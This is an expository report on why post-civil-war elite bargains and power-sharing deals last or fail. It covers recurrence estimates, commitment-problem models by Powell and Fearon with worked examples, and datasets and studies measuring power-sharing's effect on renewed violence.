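# How long inclusive and exclusive elite bargains last after civil wars

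## Civil wars that resume, and the bargains meant to end them

A civil war is an armed conflict within one state, usually between its government and one or more rebel groups. Most recent civil wars began in countries that had already had one. Such countries accounted for 57 per cent of the civil wars that began in the 1970s, 62 per cent in the 1980s, 67 per cent in the 1990s and 90 per cent in the 2000s. These figures come from Adedokun's *Post-conflict peacebuilding* (2017), which draws on the political scientist Barbara Walter and the World Bank. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2011* also gives the 90 per cent figure, counting only earlier wars within the previous thirty years.

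About half of the armed conflicts of 2024 were recurring ones, according to the conflict researcher Thorsten Gromes in *How Can Sustainable Peace Be Achieved?*, an interview with the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF). This does not show a fall from the World Bank's 90 per cent, because Gromes's figure covers every armed conflict under way that year and the World Bank's covers only new civil wars. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counted 65 active conflicts in 35 countries in 2025, the highest number since 1946.

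Some civil wars end in a deal among leaders over offices, armed force and money, and others in a victory, after which the winner decides what to share. Either arrangement can last for decades or collapse within a couple of years, and researchers disagree about why. In Adedokun's survey of the literature, some scholars attribute the difference to how the war ended, others to peacekeepers and outside guarantees, and others to poverty, ethnic division or dependence on oil.

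### How often war returns

The World Bank's figures drew criticism as soon as they appeared. Suhrke and Samset (2011), in *Cycles of violence?*, pointed out that the count included any internal conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, far below the threshold of 1,000 for a major conflict. On that basis, India had fought 20 civil wars since independence. Two conflicts in one country also counted as a repeat even if different parties fought them over different issues, half a century apart. The count began in 1945 but left out wars of independence, so newly independent states started with no past wars on record. Many states were new in the 1960s and 1970s, so the share of repeat wars was bound to rise as they aged.

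This last objection explains the low starting point better than it explains the 90 per cent, because a thirty-year look-back from the 2000s reaches the 1970s, when most former colonies were already independent. But more new states formed in the early 1990s. *Sustaining the Peace After Civil War* (Mason 2007) lists the wars that began as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, including those in Georgia, Azerbaijan, Moldova, Tajikistan, Croatia and Bosnia. Under the World Bank's method, these probably counted as first wars, which would have lowered the 1990s share and made the next decade's rise look steeper than it was.

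The share of new wars that are repeats is also a different quantity from the risk that a finished war will resume. If fifty civil wars end, ten of them resume, and no war breaks out anywhere else, then every new war is a repeat, even though only ten of the fifty finished wars resumed. The two quantities are easy to confuse here because the figure for both is 57 percent. Of the wars that began in the 1970s, 57 percent were in countries that had already had one, and *Conflict Relapse and the Sustainability of Post-Conflict Peace*, a background paper for the World Bank, gives 57 percent as the rate of relapse from 1945 to 2009.

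Estimates of the risk of relapse differ widely. Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace endures*, reports that 59 of the 105 countries that had a civil war between 1945 and 2013 relapsed at some point, and cites an estimate of 40 per cent within a decade. Palik (2025), in *Costly Concessions*, puts the risk at one half within the first five years. The University of Birmingham's *How to Prevent Civil War Recurrence* puts it at one third, counting from the signing of a peace accord. GSDRC's research summary *What's in a figure?* gives a lower estimate of about 26 per cent, with a second civil war following within five years in 13 cases. The economist Paul Collier's early estimate of 44 per cent within five years did much to spread the idea of a "conflict trap", but he later revised the figure to 23 per cent within four.

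Much of this spread arises because researchers differ on what counts as the same war. Jarland, Nygård and colleagues (2020), in *How Should We Understand Patterns of Recurring Conflict?*, found that about half of all conflict episodes had recurred, but only about 35 per cent of the pairs of opponents had fought each other again. A country can return to war because a government and its old enemy resume fighting or because a new group takes up arms, and only the first is evidence against the deal they made. The estimates suggest that between a quarter and a half of civil wars resume within five years, though the higher figures depend on looser definitions.

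Repeat civil wars are also concentrated in certain countries. In one standard list, which Mason summarises, 108 civil wars between 1945 and 1997 took place in 54 countries. Twenty-six had a single war, so the other 28 had 82 between them. The length of peace between wars varies a good deal. For conflicts between 1945 and 2009, Adedokun cites an average of 10.6 years of peace afterwards and a median of six, and Iraq went 33 years before its next civil war. Mason also notes that several studies find peace less likely to break down the longer it has lasted, whatever the country's economy or political system.

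### Elites, bargains and settlements

Usually, only a few people can restart a war or prevent one. An elite, as used here, is a person or small group with the power to make decisions for many others and with followers who will carry them out. One example is Walid Jumblatt, who led a political party and a militia during Lebanon's civil war of 1975 to 1990. An elite bargain is an agreement, or a series of agreements, that explicitly redivides power and resources among elites. Lebanon's factions made one at Taif in 1989, when they moved powers from the president to the cabinet and gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament.

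An inclusive bargain gives the main rival factions a share of power and resources. Northern Ireland's 1998 agreement, for example, brought unionists and Irish nationalists into one government. An exclusive bargain leaves out some of the main factions. The 2001 Bonn Agreement for Afghanistan left out the Taliban. Power-sharing means rules or appointments that guarantee former enemies places in national or regional government, the army or the economy. Under Burundi's 2000 peace agreement, for instance, no ethnic group could hold more than half the posts in the army.

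Much of what elites divide is rent, which is income above what competition would allow, earned from privileged access to sources such as oil, licences or public office. A trader with the only licence to import fuel can charge more than he could if he had competitors, and the extra income is rent. Recurrence is the return of civil war after it has ended, as in Chechnya, where the war that stopped in 1996 resumed in 1999. Researchers require different numbers of deaths and years of peace to count a recurrence, depending on the dataset.

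Particular bargains rest on a political settlement, the underlying distribution of power in a society. In Lebanon, the Shia movement Hezbollah kept its weapons after 1990, when most other militias disarmed, and its power has never matched its number of parliamentary seats. *Securing and Sustaining Elite Bargains that Reduce Violent Conflict* (Cheng, Goodhand and Meehan, 2018) draws on 21 case studies that the British government commissioned from country experts. Its main explanation is the fit between bargain and settlement. It argues that large-scale violence subsides only when the benefits elites receive are in line with the power they hold. It calls a gap between the two misalignment, which gives a well-armed faction with few government offices a reason to reopen the deal by force.

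The best available test suggests that it is too strong to say bargains last only when they match the distribution of power. Gromes (2025), in *Sustaining Peace After Civil War*, compared the military balance with the scale of political compromise after 48 civil wars that ended between 1990 and 2009, each with at least 1,000 deaths. Peace was less stable where the two diverged, but the connection was weaker than Gromes had expected. The idea is also hard to apply to any single case because, as Cheng and colleagues accept, the distribution of power is often unclear or disputed just after a war. If nobody can measure it until fighting resumes, a failed bargain will always look misaligned in hindsight. Gromes avoids this by coding military power separately for each year after the war. The balance can also shift after a deal is signed, which creates a commitment problem, where a deal that both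 sides prefer to war can fail because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish conflicts over access to the state, resources or political rights, where the parties can trade shares, from conflicts over secession or hardened ethnic identity, where one side's demand rules out the other's. A conflict can change from the second kind to the first. In Aceh, Indonesia, the rebels gave up their claim to independence in 2005 in return for self-government, and the dispute became one over how much autonomy the province would have.

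Horizontal inclusion concerns which rival leaders have a place in the bargain, and vertical inclusion concerns relations between those leaders and the people they claim to represent. A deal that gives every militia commander a ministry, but sends the fighters home unpaid and provides no schools for their villages, has high horizontal inclusion and low vertical inclusion. Cheng and colleagues argue that sharing rents among leaders may hold a coalition together better than formal power-sharing or a common political programme. But they found no guarantee that the benefits reach the wider population, and such deals can deepen the inequality and grievances that helped to start the war. They are also wary of formal power-sharing because fixed quotas for ethnic or religious groups tend to entrench the divisions along which people fought. There is a separate dispute over how many rivals a bargain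 must include, and the World Bank's position was that it should be "inclusive enough".

### Why armed elites keep the peace

Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast developed a general account of why leaders with private armies might choose not to use them. In what they call a limited access order, elites keep the peace by reserving rents for themselves. Several leaders have armed followers, and none is strong enough to disarm the rest. Each holds a privilege that outsiders cannot get, such as a port, a mining concession or a ministry. War would interrupt the income from it, so each leader has to weigh the possible gains from an attack against a certain loss. If a commander earns $10 million a year from a port and a war would close it for three years, an attack costs $30 million in lost income, plus the expense of fighting. Keeping newcomers out of the market helps keep the peace,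 because open competition would shrink the profits and weaken the reason to hold back. Property is only as safe as the bargain, since no independent court or police force protects it. The commander keeps the port for as long as the other armed leaders prefer the arrangement to fighting, and the security of a merchant under the commander's protection depends on the same arrangement.

### Three ways a bargain can fail

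The most visible way a bargain fails is renewed war. A bargain can also fail without a return to war, when the stronger partner removes the weaker from office, or jails or kills its leaders. In 1994 the Lebanese government banned the Lebanese Forces, a Christian party that had been one of the main wartime militias, and arrested its leader, Samir Geagea, who had supported the Taif Agreement. Geagea spent eleven years in prison, and the civil war did not resume. A third kind of failure is the seizure of a partner's assets. After Zimbabwe's war of independence, Robert Mugabe's party governed in coalition with its rival, ZAPU, whose former fighters had invested their demobilisation pay in farms and businesses. In 1982 the government announced that it had found hidden weapons on some of these properties, confiscated them, and dismissed ZAPU's leader, Joshua Nkomo, from the cabinet.

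The collapse of a bargain can lead to renewed violence, as in Zimbabwe, where the army went on to kill thousands of civilians in the region where ZAPU had most of its support. But a bargain can also end without a return to war. Statistics on recurrence record only the return of fighting above some number of deaths, so they count Lebanon after 1994 as at peace, though the bargain was over for one of the signatories. A new rebel group can also start a war while the original partners go on sharing power. The length of a peace is therefore an imperfect measure of the length of a bargain, and it is likely to overstate how safe a weaker party's share is.

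### How long a peace lasts and how good it is

A peace can also last without benefiting most of the people who live under it. Cheng and colleagues sort the aftermath of elite bargains into three outcomes: a return to large-scale violence; "elite capture", where the fighting stops but the leaders keep the benefits; and "developmental peace", where the bargain opens the way to a more stable and inclusive political settlement. Where bargains held, elite capture was the most common result. None of the 21 cases was a clear example of a country going straight from war to developmental peace. Leaders often agree to stop fighting because they expect to profit from peace, so Cheng and colleagues do not attribute this pattern to bad luck or poor negotiation.

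Violence can continue after a war ends. The World Bank reports that El Salvador, Guatemala and South Africa all suffered high levels of violent crime after negotiating successful political agreements. Cheng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of violence: violence that elites use to compete for power; violence built into the settlement itself, for example through an understanding about who may use force against whom; and violence that a weak state fails to prevent. A bargain can end the first kind without affecting the other two.

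The two aims can conflict. Excluding a commander with a record of atrocities may be right, and may lead to a better state later, but it leaves a powerful person outside the deal. Pushing for rapid reform risks widening the gap between the new rules and the actual distribution of power, while accepting that distribution risks entrenching it. Assessments of a bargain can also depend heavily on the period examined. Cheng and colleagues cite Mozambique's first postwar decade, from 1992 to 2002, as a move towards developmental peace, but also list the country among their examples of elite capture.

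Still, a lasting peace has value even when its terms are poor. Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that an average economy with fighting on its territory loses about 7 per cent of output over five years. Output recovered part of the loss where peace held afterwards, mostly because people went back to work, but did not recover where the conflict resumed.

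## Why promises to share power are hard to keep

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If a government and a rebel group both know roughly how a war would end, they could agree on shares that match their chances of winning and also divide what the fighting would have destroyed. They often fight anyway. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that there are two broad explanations: either the sides lack information about each other, or they cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

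James Fearon applied the problem of trust to civil wars in 1998 and restated the argument in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (2004). A minority group expects the state to grow stronger relative to the group's own forces. Even if the government sincerely offers the minority's region autonomy, nothing stops it from taking that autonomy back once it has the upper hand. The minority's leaders foresee this, so they may start a war while they still have a good chance of winning. The government, too, would have been better off if it could have bound itself to the deal.

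### How large a shift in power leads to war

A simplified version of Powell's model shows how large the shift has to be. Two sides divide a country's income, which is 1 each year. One side is growing stronger and the other is declining. If they fight, the winner takes everything that survives the war. Four symbols describe the situation:

- δ, the discount factor, is the value today of an income of 1 that arrives next year.
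- d is the share of all present and future income that a war destroys.
- p is the declining side's chance of winning if it fights now.
- p' is its chance of winning if it fights next year.

An income of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/(1−δ) today. War leaves a share 1−d of that, and the declining side wins it with probability p, so fighting now is worth p(1−d)/(1−δ). If the declining side waits, the most it can receive this year is the whole income, 1. From next year, the stronger side needs to offer it only as much as it could then expect to win by fighting. The declining side therefore fights if

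p(1−d)/(1−δ) > 1 + δp'(1−d)/(1−δ)

Suppose that the discount factor δ is 0.9, war destroys a share d = 0.2 of income, and the declining side's chance of winning a war now is p = 0.5. If the country's annual income is 1, all future income is worth 10 and war would leave 8 of it, so fighting now is worth 4 to the declining side. If that side instead takes the whole of this year's income and fights next year, when its chance of winning is p', it can expect 1 + 7.2p', which is less than 4 if p' is below about 0.42. A fall in its chance of winning from 50 per cent to 40 per cent is therefore enough to cause a war, even if the other side offers it the country's entire income for the year.

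If p' falls to 0.1, what the declining side can count on from next year is worth only 0.72 today. To prevent war, the rising side would have to hand over the remaining 3.28 at once, about 3.3 years of the country's income. It would still gain, because peace on those terms leaves it with 6 and war leaves it with 4. But this year's income is only 1, so it would have to find the rest elsewhere. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, suggests borrowing or foreign aid. Even then, the stronger side might later seize what it had paid, as Zimbabwe's government did with the farms of ZAPU's former fighters.

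These figures assume that the rising side makes all the offers and so keeps everything that peace saves. Powell's 2006 article uses a looser condition, based on the most that the rising side could credibly promise, which is everything except what it could win for itself by fighting. Under that condition, peace in the example survives as long as p' is at least about 0.17, and if p' falls to 0.1, the necessary upfront payment is about 1.5 years' income. Where the threshold falls between 0.17 and 0.42 in a real case depends on how much of the gain from peace the weaker side can still obtain after its decline.

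Powell's general version of the looser condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, the amount that peace saves. When both sides care almost as much about the future as the present, war occurs only if the declining side's chance of winning falls by more than d/(1−d), or 25 percentage points in the example. Powell accepts that such a large shift may seem implausible, especially since a side that sees itself weakening can spend more on arms.

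### Governments that are weak only for a time

Fearon's 2004 model concerns a government that is usually strong but sometimes suffers a shock, such as an economic crisis, the loss of foreign aid or the death of a dictator. Rebels in an outlying region can fight only when the government is weak. The government would then like to promise them autonomy, but both sides know it will probably recover. The less often it expects to be weak, the less it has to fear from breaking its word, and the harder it is to make a deal.

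In this model, the average war lasts 25 years if each side has a 2 per cent chance of decisive victory in any year, even though both sides would prefer some form of shared control throughout. The model also gives an unusual reason why it is hard to make peace with rebels who earn money from drugs or diamonds. These rebels still gain from a settlement, but they need a larger share to accept one, and the more the government gives away, the more it is tempted to take back later.

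Fearon compared these predictions with 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. Wars that grew out of coups or popular revolutions had a median length of 2.1 years, compared with an estimated nine years for the rest. Wars tended to be long when rebels relied on contraband, or when a local minority fought state-supported migrants over land. Fearon attributes the length of the land conflicts to a commitment problem, because both sides know that the migrants will press the government to break any agreement on autonomy.

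The model's fit with the data is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fearon built the model to explain patterns he had already found by searching the same data. He writes that he should have set aside a third or a half of the cases to test those patterns on, and he describes the role of commitment in these wars as a conjecture.

### Why disarmament is so dangerous

States that make peace with each other usually keep their armies, so each can still punish the other for breaking the terms. After a civil war, however, the rebels are normally expected to disband or join the national army. A rebel force that had an even chance of winning may have almost no chance a year later. The peace agreement itself causes this shift in power, and few economic or political changes could cause one as quickly.

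Fearon and Laitin (2008), in *Civil war termination*, describe three promises that the sides cannot credibly make. Partners in a shared government cannot promise not to take full control. Whoever takes control cannot promise to spare the loser, and a loser who survives cannot promise not to go back to war. Each of these problems makes the others worse. If a defeated partner could return with an army, the winner has a reason to kill or imprison its leaders even if the two sides don't hate each other, and all sides know this before they sign the deal.

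Losing a war carries the same danger, but Fearon and Laitin argue that leaders may still choose to fight on because fighting postpones it. Rebel leaders who come out of hiding to take up ministries can lose everything within weeks, while in a stalemated war neither side is likely to eliminate the other in any given year. If each side loses little enough in a year of war, both may prefer fighting to sharing power.

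Rebels could instead keep their weapons and promise not to use them. Fearon also raises this possibility and doubts that full disarmament is necessary to end a civil war, although he notes that many settlements have required it and that it often obstructed them. Hezbollah, for example, kept its weapons after Lebanon's war. But an armed peace is expensive. In another of Powell's models, each side spends part of its income every year on deterring the other. If both sides are patient and together spend a larger share of income on arms than a war would destroy, at least one would rather fight. With d at 0.2, this happens once military spending exceeds a fifth of the country's income. Few countries would spend that much for long, so for most of them cost alone does not rule out leaving both sides armed.

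Disarming in stages is another way to address the problem. In the worked example, the declining side could accept a fall in its chance of winning from 50 per cent to 42 per cent in the first year, then to 32, 22 and 11 per cent, and finally to zero. At each stage it would still have enough force to make the stronger side pay. But the stronger side would have to hand over the country's entire income for four years and most of it in the fifth. After that, the declining side could not enforce any further payment.

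Powell describes a similar result from an unpublished 1996 paper by Fearon about territory that gives its holder a military advantage. If each concession shifts the balance only slightly, the sides never fight, and the weaker one keeps making concessions. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, greatly strengthens the other side. If weapons work like territory, gradual disarmament may prevent a war without protecting the weaker side's share. The bargain would then fail in peacetime, as it did for the Lebanese Forces in 1994.

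### Private information and indivisible stakes

The main rival explanation is private information. Each side knows its own strength and determination better than its opponent does, and has a reason to exaggerate them to get better terms. Suppose a government is bargaining with rebels over a prize worth 1, and war would destroy a fifth of it. Weak rebels would have a 30 per cent chance of victory and so would accept 0.24, while strong rebels would have a 60 per cent chance and would accept 0.48. An offer of 0.48 guarantees peace and leaves the government with 0.52. But if the government thinks there is only a one in four chance that the rebels are strong, offering 0.24 would leave it with about 0.65 on average, even after allowing for the risk of war. It therefore makes the low offer and accepts a one in four chance of war.

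This account plausibly explains why many wars start, but it explains less well why they continue, because fighting reveals the missing information. A quarter of the wars in Fearon's data lasted at least 12 years. He argues that after a few years, guerrillas and soldiers know each other's numbers, tactics and resolve quite well. He writes that the two sides in Sri Lanka each hoped to win through luck and effort, but that it is hard to believe either had secret reasons for optimism after so long.

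Powell also objects that in the standard models, a side that knows everything about its opponent always prefers making concessions, however large, to going to war. He thinks this misreads cases in which better information made a side less willing to compromise. After the occupation of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became surer of Hitler's aims and concluded that it could not satisfy them. Another of Powell's examples is the United States' attitude to the hard-core Taliban.

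Powell does not rule out private information as a cause of long wars. Some theoretical models show that it can delay settlement for a long time, and he calls the emphasis on commitment a research "bet". He suggests that private information may prolong the fighting at first and commitment problems later. Opponents who can be satisfied would settle early, once each had learned enough about the other, and the long wars would be those in which no credible offer was large enough.

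Another proposed cause is an indivisible stake, such as a holy site or a capital city that only one side can control. Powell argues that this is a commitment problem too. If each side has an even chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the prize's value, fighting is worth 0.4 of the original value to each. Tossing a coin for the prize is worth 0.5, so both should prefer the coin. But the loser of the toss still has an army and would do better by going to war, for an expected 0.4, than by accepting nothing, so neither side can credibly promise beforehand to accept a loss. Fearon argued in 1995 that leaders can usually compensate the side that gives way with money or concessions on other issues. The deal in Aceh supports this to some extent, because independence had looked indivisible. Powell's argument works less well for people who would regard a coin toss over a sacred place as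 an insult, because it assumes that they care about who gets the prize and not how it is decided.

### What the model leaves out

The basic model treats each side as a single person with one set of interests. Powell relaxes this by dividing one side into a faction in power and a faction out of power. Suppose the faction in power takes 90 per cent of whatever its side obtains and the other faction gets 10 per cent. Its leader has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power if there is peace, and a 90 per cent chance if he fights and wins. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.2, as before, his side as a whole would gain from any settlement that gave it more than 0.4 of the total. But the leader prefers peace only if his side gets at least about 0.66, and the opponent will concede no more than 0.6. They therefore fight, although most people on both sides would have been better off with a settlement. Powell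 wrote this model about states, but a rebel commander who expects younger politicians to replace him after the war faces the same choice.

The simple inequality also assumes that both sides know exactly what p' will be, but Powell's more general version allows for uncertainty. In the worked example, if the declining side's chances will either drop to 0.1 next year or stay at 0.5, a probability of about 21 per cent that they drop is enough to cause war. A faction that does not expect to lose strength, however, has no reason to fight early and may sign a deal it later regrets.

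The assumption that the winner takes everything is harder to defend. Many civil wars end without a decisive victor, and defeated groups often survive to fight again. If victory is worth less than the whole prize, fighting now is less attractive than the inequality implies. In a related objection, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that existing accounts of the commitment problem do not explain how peace returns, which the historian Geoffrey Blainey held a theory of war should also do. In the simple model, peace returns only because the war has eliminated one of the sides.

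Real conflicts also tend to involve more than two parties. If a third group or a foreign state changes sides, the balance between the other two can shift within days. Sudden shifts in power are therefore more plausible than in a contest between two armies that grow or shrink slowly.

### How the theory has fared in tests

Powell regards studies of American state politics as the strongest statistical evidence for the basic mechanism. Parties that expect to lose control of a legislature are more likely to pass rules that make their policies hard to reverse, even when the rules are inefficient. He accepts that this evidence has limited relevance to civil wars, because countries emerging from war often lack the clear rules about who holds power that a legislature has.

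Fearon and Laitin examined how 119 civil wars since 1955 had ended, and classed each by whether the rebels had won the power they sought, with or without a formal agreement. Power-sharing was rare in wars for control of the central government. Rebels took over in about a quarter of these wars, and governments defeated them more than twice as often. Deals were somewhat more common in separatist wars, where they took the form of regional autonomy. They then studied 30 randomly chosen wars in detail and found that the arrival or departure of foreign support often ended the fighting.

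We would expect this if compromise is hard to enforce and wars continue until one side gains a clear advantage. But losing a foreign backer also makes an army weaker and poorer, which could end a war whether or not the sides had failed to settle because they could not trust each other's promises. The narratives are better evidence of how wars end than of why the sides did not agree earlier.

The theory has been less successful at predicting whether wars recur. Several scholars used it to argue that military victory should be the best protection against another war, since victory settles which side is stronger and removes the need for promises between them. *Bargaining Theory, Civil War Outcomes, and War Recurrence*, a review of this research, reports that a growing number of tests cast doubt on this claim. It attributes the problem partly to the use of a theory designed for wars between states.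 Another reason the prediction might fail, suggested by Fearon and Laitin's third promise, is that a defeated group that survives may become strong enough to fight again.

These results are stronger evidence against the claim about victory than against the commitment problem as a whole. The inequality predicts that a bargain is at risk when one side expects to lose strength rapidly, but a study that compares victories with settlements does not measure expectations. Some recurrences also do not test the theory, because new rebel groups start them.

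Other findings fit the theory but don't confirm it. Mason notes that peace tends to become more secure the longer it lasts, which makes sense if the most dangerous shift in power comes soon after the signing. But the same pattern would appear if the most fragile agreements collapsed first. Barbara Walter's argument that outside guarantees can help former enemies get through disarmament applies the theory more directly, because such guarantees could make the promises credible.

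## How inclusion, implementation and their effects are measured

Studies of whether power-sharing keeps the peace use widely differing lists of cases. *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building* (Sambanis 2020) compares several. Fearon and Laitin found only nine cases after civil wars since 1945. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie found more than 30 in a period ending in 1998, and Cammett and Malesky, who extended Hartzell and Hoddie's list to 2010, found 53. The counts differ partly because Fearon and Laitin counted outcomes, while the others counted agreed rules.

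### Rules, texts and practice

An influential classification by Graham, Miller and Strøm distinguishes three types of power-sharing:

- Inclusive power-sharing gives rival groups places in the central government, as in a coalition of all the main parties.
- Dispersive power-sharing divides authority among groups, usually by giving regions self-government.
- Constraining power-sharing limits what anyone in office can do, for example through courts that can overturn laws.

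Mueller and Rauh (2023) note in *Building Bridges to Peace* that diplomats use "power-sharing" mainly for coalition governments. An academic finding that power-sharing works may therefore concern constraining rules, which guarantee no former enemy a post and which a mediator would call something else.

Much of the evidence comes from five datasets:

| Dataset | What it records | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
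| Ethnic Power Relations (EPR) | Each ethnic group's actual access to executive power, year by year | 853 groups, 1946–2017 in the 2018 version |
| PA-X | Provisions in the texts of peace agreements, including partial and interim ones | Agreements since 1989 |
| Political Agreements in Internal Conflicts (PAIC) | Provisions in agreements that reform public institutions | 286 agreements, 1989–2016 |
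| Peace Accords Matrix | How far the parties have carried out each provision, year by year | 34 comprehensive accords, 1989–2012 |
| Power-Sharing Event Dataset | Which promises of power-sharing the parties put into practice, and when | Agreements signed 1989–2006 |

For EPR, country experts judge whether each politically active ethnic group rules alone, shares executive power or has no regular place in the executive. They consider who holds the presidency, cabinet seats and other senior posts, including those in the army, whether or not a formal rule put them there. The political scientist Julian Wucherpfennig reports in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* that the experts classed Shia Arabs and Kurds in Iraq as sharing power from 2012 to 2017, and Sunni Arabs as excluded.

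PA-X includes early steps in a negotiation as well as final settlements, so one peace process can produce many entries. *The dataset of Political Agreements in Internal Conflicts (PAIC)* (Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues, 2020) leaves out ceasefires and purely procedural deals. It codes a clause as "prescriptive" if it sets a deadline, a procedure or a specific result, and as "enabling" if it only states an intention. It also separates representation (who gets seats) from participation (how the people in those seats take decisions). Two thirds of the agreements promised some group representation, but only 17 per cent set rules for decisions. Under many of these agreements, a former rebel could join the cabinet with no protection against being outvoted.

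### Coding the Taif Agreement

The answers can differ a good deal even for one agreement. Fontana and colleagues code the Taif Agreement's equal split of Lebanon's 108 parliamentary seats between Christians and Muslims as prescriptive representation in the legislature. They also code prescriptive representation in the civil service, judiciary and army, because another clause abolished religious quotas in most public jobs but reserved the top posts for Christians and Muslims in equal numbers. These codes describe the 1989 text, so later events don't change them.

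Under EPR's rules, a coder would instead look at who held office each year. By convention, Lebanon's president is a Maronite Christian and its prime minister a Sunni Muslim, so both communities would count as sharing power. They would still have counted after the 1994 ban on the Lebanese Forces, because a Maronite remained president. Neither method records this party's removal from the bargain, because PAIC covers only the agreement's text and EPR tracks communities rather than the parties that compete to lead them. The Power-Sharing Event Dataset does not include Taif.

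Cyprus is a more extreme case of practice differing from the rules. Its 1960 constitution, still formally in force, gives Turkish Cypriots a large share of central government. But as Sambanis points out, the island has been partitioned in practice since the Turkish invasion of 1974, and Turkish Cypriots take no part in that government. Graham, Miller and Strøm still list Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 among the best examples of inclusive power-sharing because of its constitution.

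### Does more power-sharing mean a longer peace?

Hartzell and Hoddie's *Crafting Peace* (2007) remains a standard reference for the view that power sharing helps peace last. They checked whether each negotiated settlement shared political, military, territorial and economic power, and estimated the risk of renewed war over the next five years. The more of these kinds of power a settlement shared, the lower the risk. This may be because a group with officers in the army and control of a region has more ways to resist when its partner breaks a promise.

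Fontana and colleagues repeated the test with PAIC, using the same statistical method and six dimensions: political, economic, military, judicial, civil service, and other bodies or commissions. They estimated that each extra dimension cut the risk of renewed conflict by about 17 per cent, but the estimate was not statistically significant. Its margin of error runs from a cut of about 40 per cent to an increase of almost 20 per cent, so the replication neither confirms nor contradicts the original finding.

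The two samples also differ. PAIC covers only agreements since 1989, includes some that settled political crises rather than civil wars, and averages nearly five agreements per country. The replication left out territorial self-government, but adding it back did not change the conclusion.

When Fontana and colleagues tested the six dimensions separately, only power-sharing in commissions was associated with a significantly lower risk, about 64 per cent lower. In Burundi, for example, the government and the armed movements both had seats on the commission that monitored the ceasefire. The researchers suggest that commissions may help because they start work early and let leaders pass on responsibility for unpopular decisions. But with six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, there is about a one in four chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Peace processes that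 get as far as settling who sits on each commission may also have been going well already.

### The selection problem

Leaders do not sign power-sharing deals at random, so comparing relapse rates in countries with and without deals can misstate the deals' effect. Suppose that 100 wars end, 50 in a fragile peace with a 60 per cent risk of relapse and 50 in a sturdier peace with a 20 per cent risk, and that a deal cuts either risk by a quarter. If leaders sign 40 deals in the fragile cases and ten in the sturdier ones, 39 per cent of countries with deals relapse, compared with 28 per cent of those without. The deals look harmful even though each one reduced the risk. If leaders instead sign ten deals in the fragile cases and 40 in the sturdier ones, 21 per cent of countries with deals relapse, compared with 52 per cent of those without. The deals then appear to cut the risk by about 60 per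 cent instead of a quarter.

A government could plausibly share power only with groups it fears, or exclude the most dangerous groups because it fears a coup.

*Endogenizing Power-Sharing After Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Wucherpfennig 2011), an early draft, found signs of the first pattern. Of 91 ethnic groups that had fought in civil wars, 30 had a better political status in the year after the war than in the year before it. An ordinary regression found no connection between these gains and a return to war within ten years. Wucherpfennig then estimated two equations together, one for which groups gained status and one for which returned to war, and allowed unmeasured causes to affect both. The unmeasured causes that made gains more likely also made war more likely. After he allowed for this, gains in status went with a much lower risk of war, an effect about as large as that of a government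 victory.

This reversal comes from a small sample and depends on an assumption about how the unmeasured causes vary. Every rebel victory in the data also counts as a gain in status. The analysis controls for victory but does not isolate bargains between sides that both survived.

Wucherpfennig's later article derives the selection from a simple game. A government either excludes a rival group or gives it a share x of power, and the group then decides whether to fight. The group's chance of winning is p and its cost of fighting is c. The government's promise has credibility Ω, between 0 and 1, so the group values the share at Ωx. An excluded group stays peaceful if p ≤ c, and one with a share stays peaceful if p ≤ c + Ωx.

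Let c be 0.2, x be 0.4 and Ω be 0.75. A group with at most a 20 per cent chance of winning never fights, so the government gives it nothing. A group with more than a 50 per cent chance fights whatever it receives, so the government excludes it too. Between these limits, a share prevents war, but the government offers one only if

p > Ωx + r − g

where g is the government's own cost of fighting and r is the value of showing other potential challengers that it is tough. If both are 0.2, the government shares power only with groups whose chance of winning is between 30 and 50 per cent. It would rather fight those between 20 and 30 per cent. If its promises became less credible and Ω fell to 0.25, any group with more than a 30 per cent chance would fight even if it had a share.

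In this model, the groups that share power are more dangerous than the weakest groups and less dangerous than the strongest, so simply comparing them with the other groups could overstate or understate the effect of sharing power. Wucherpfennig built a statistical model with the same structure and applied it to 29,734 observations from EPR, each covering one group in one year. The data include 221 outbreaks of conflict. He found that governments share power in anticipation of conflict, and that sharing power reduces conflict on average.

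The data include many groups that had never fought, so this is better evidence about power-sharing in general than about bargains after wars. The model also assumes that each side knows the other's strength, and it measures a group's chance of winning by its share of the population, which is crude in a country where a small group commands the army.

### Matching agreements with equally dangerous situations

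Mueller and Rauh did not model the decision to share power. They looked for situations that seemed just as dangerous but produced no agreement, in five steps:

1. They counted deaths from political violence in each country and month from 1989 to 2021.
2. They trained a machine-learning model to forecast violence over the next 12 months from past violence alone, using only what was known at the time of each forecast.
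3. They took a window of 6, 12 or 18 months on either side of each agreement and dropped windows that overlapped.
4. They drew imaginary signing dates from periods without agreements, choosing them so that the forecasts beforehand had the same distribution as those before real agreements. This kept peaceful countries such as Sweden out of the comparison.
5. They compared the change in violence after real agreements with the change after the imaginary ones, a method called difference-in-differences.

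For example, suppose that the share of months with at least one death fell from 70 to 50 per cent after real agreements and from 70 to 64 per cent after imaginary ones. The estimated effect would be a fall of 14 percentage points.

PA-X contains more than 440 power-sharing agreements for this period. Seventy-three are comprehensive, meaning that the parties settled substantive issues to try to resolve the whole conflict. Far fewer remained after Mueller and Rauh dropped the overlapping windows. The table gives the estimated falls in violence, with the number of agreements in brackets. The figures for deaths are approximate conversions from a logarithmic scale.

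| Months on either side | All agreements: months with any death | All agreements: number of deaths | Comprehensive: months with any death | Comprehensive: number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 points (135) | 13% | 7 points (59) | 33% |
| 12 | 9 points (71) | 29% | 14 points (47) | 52% |
| 18 | 12 points (47) | 35% | 14 points (44) | 59% |

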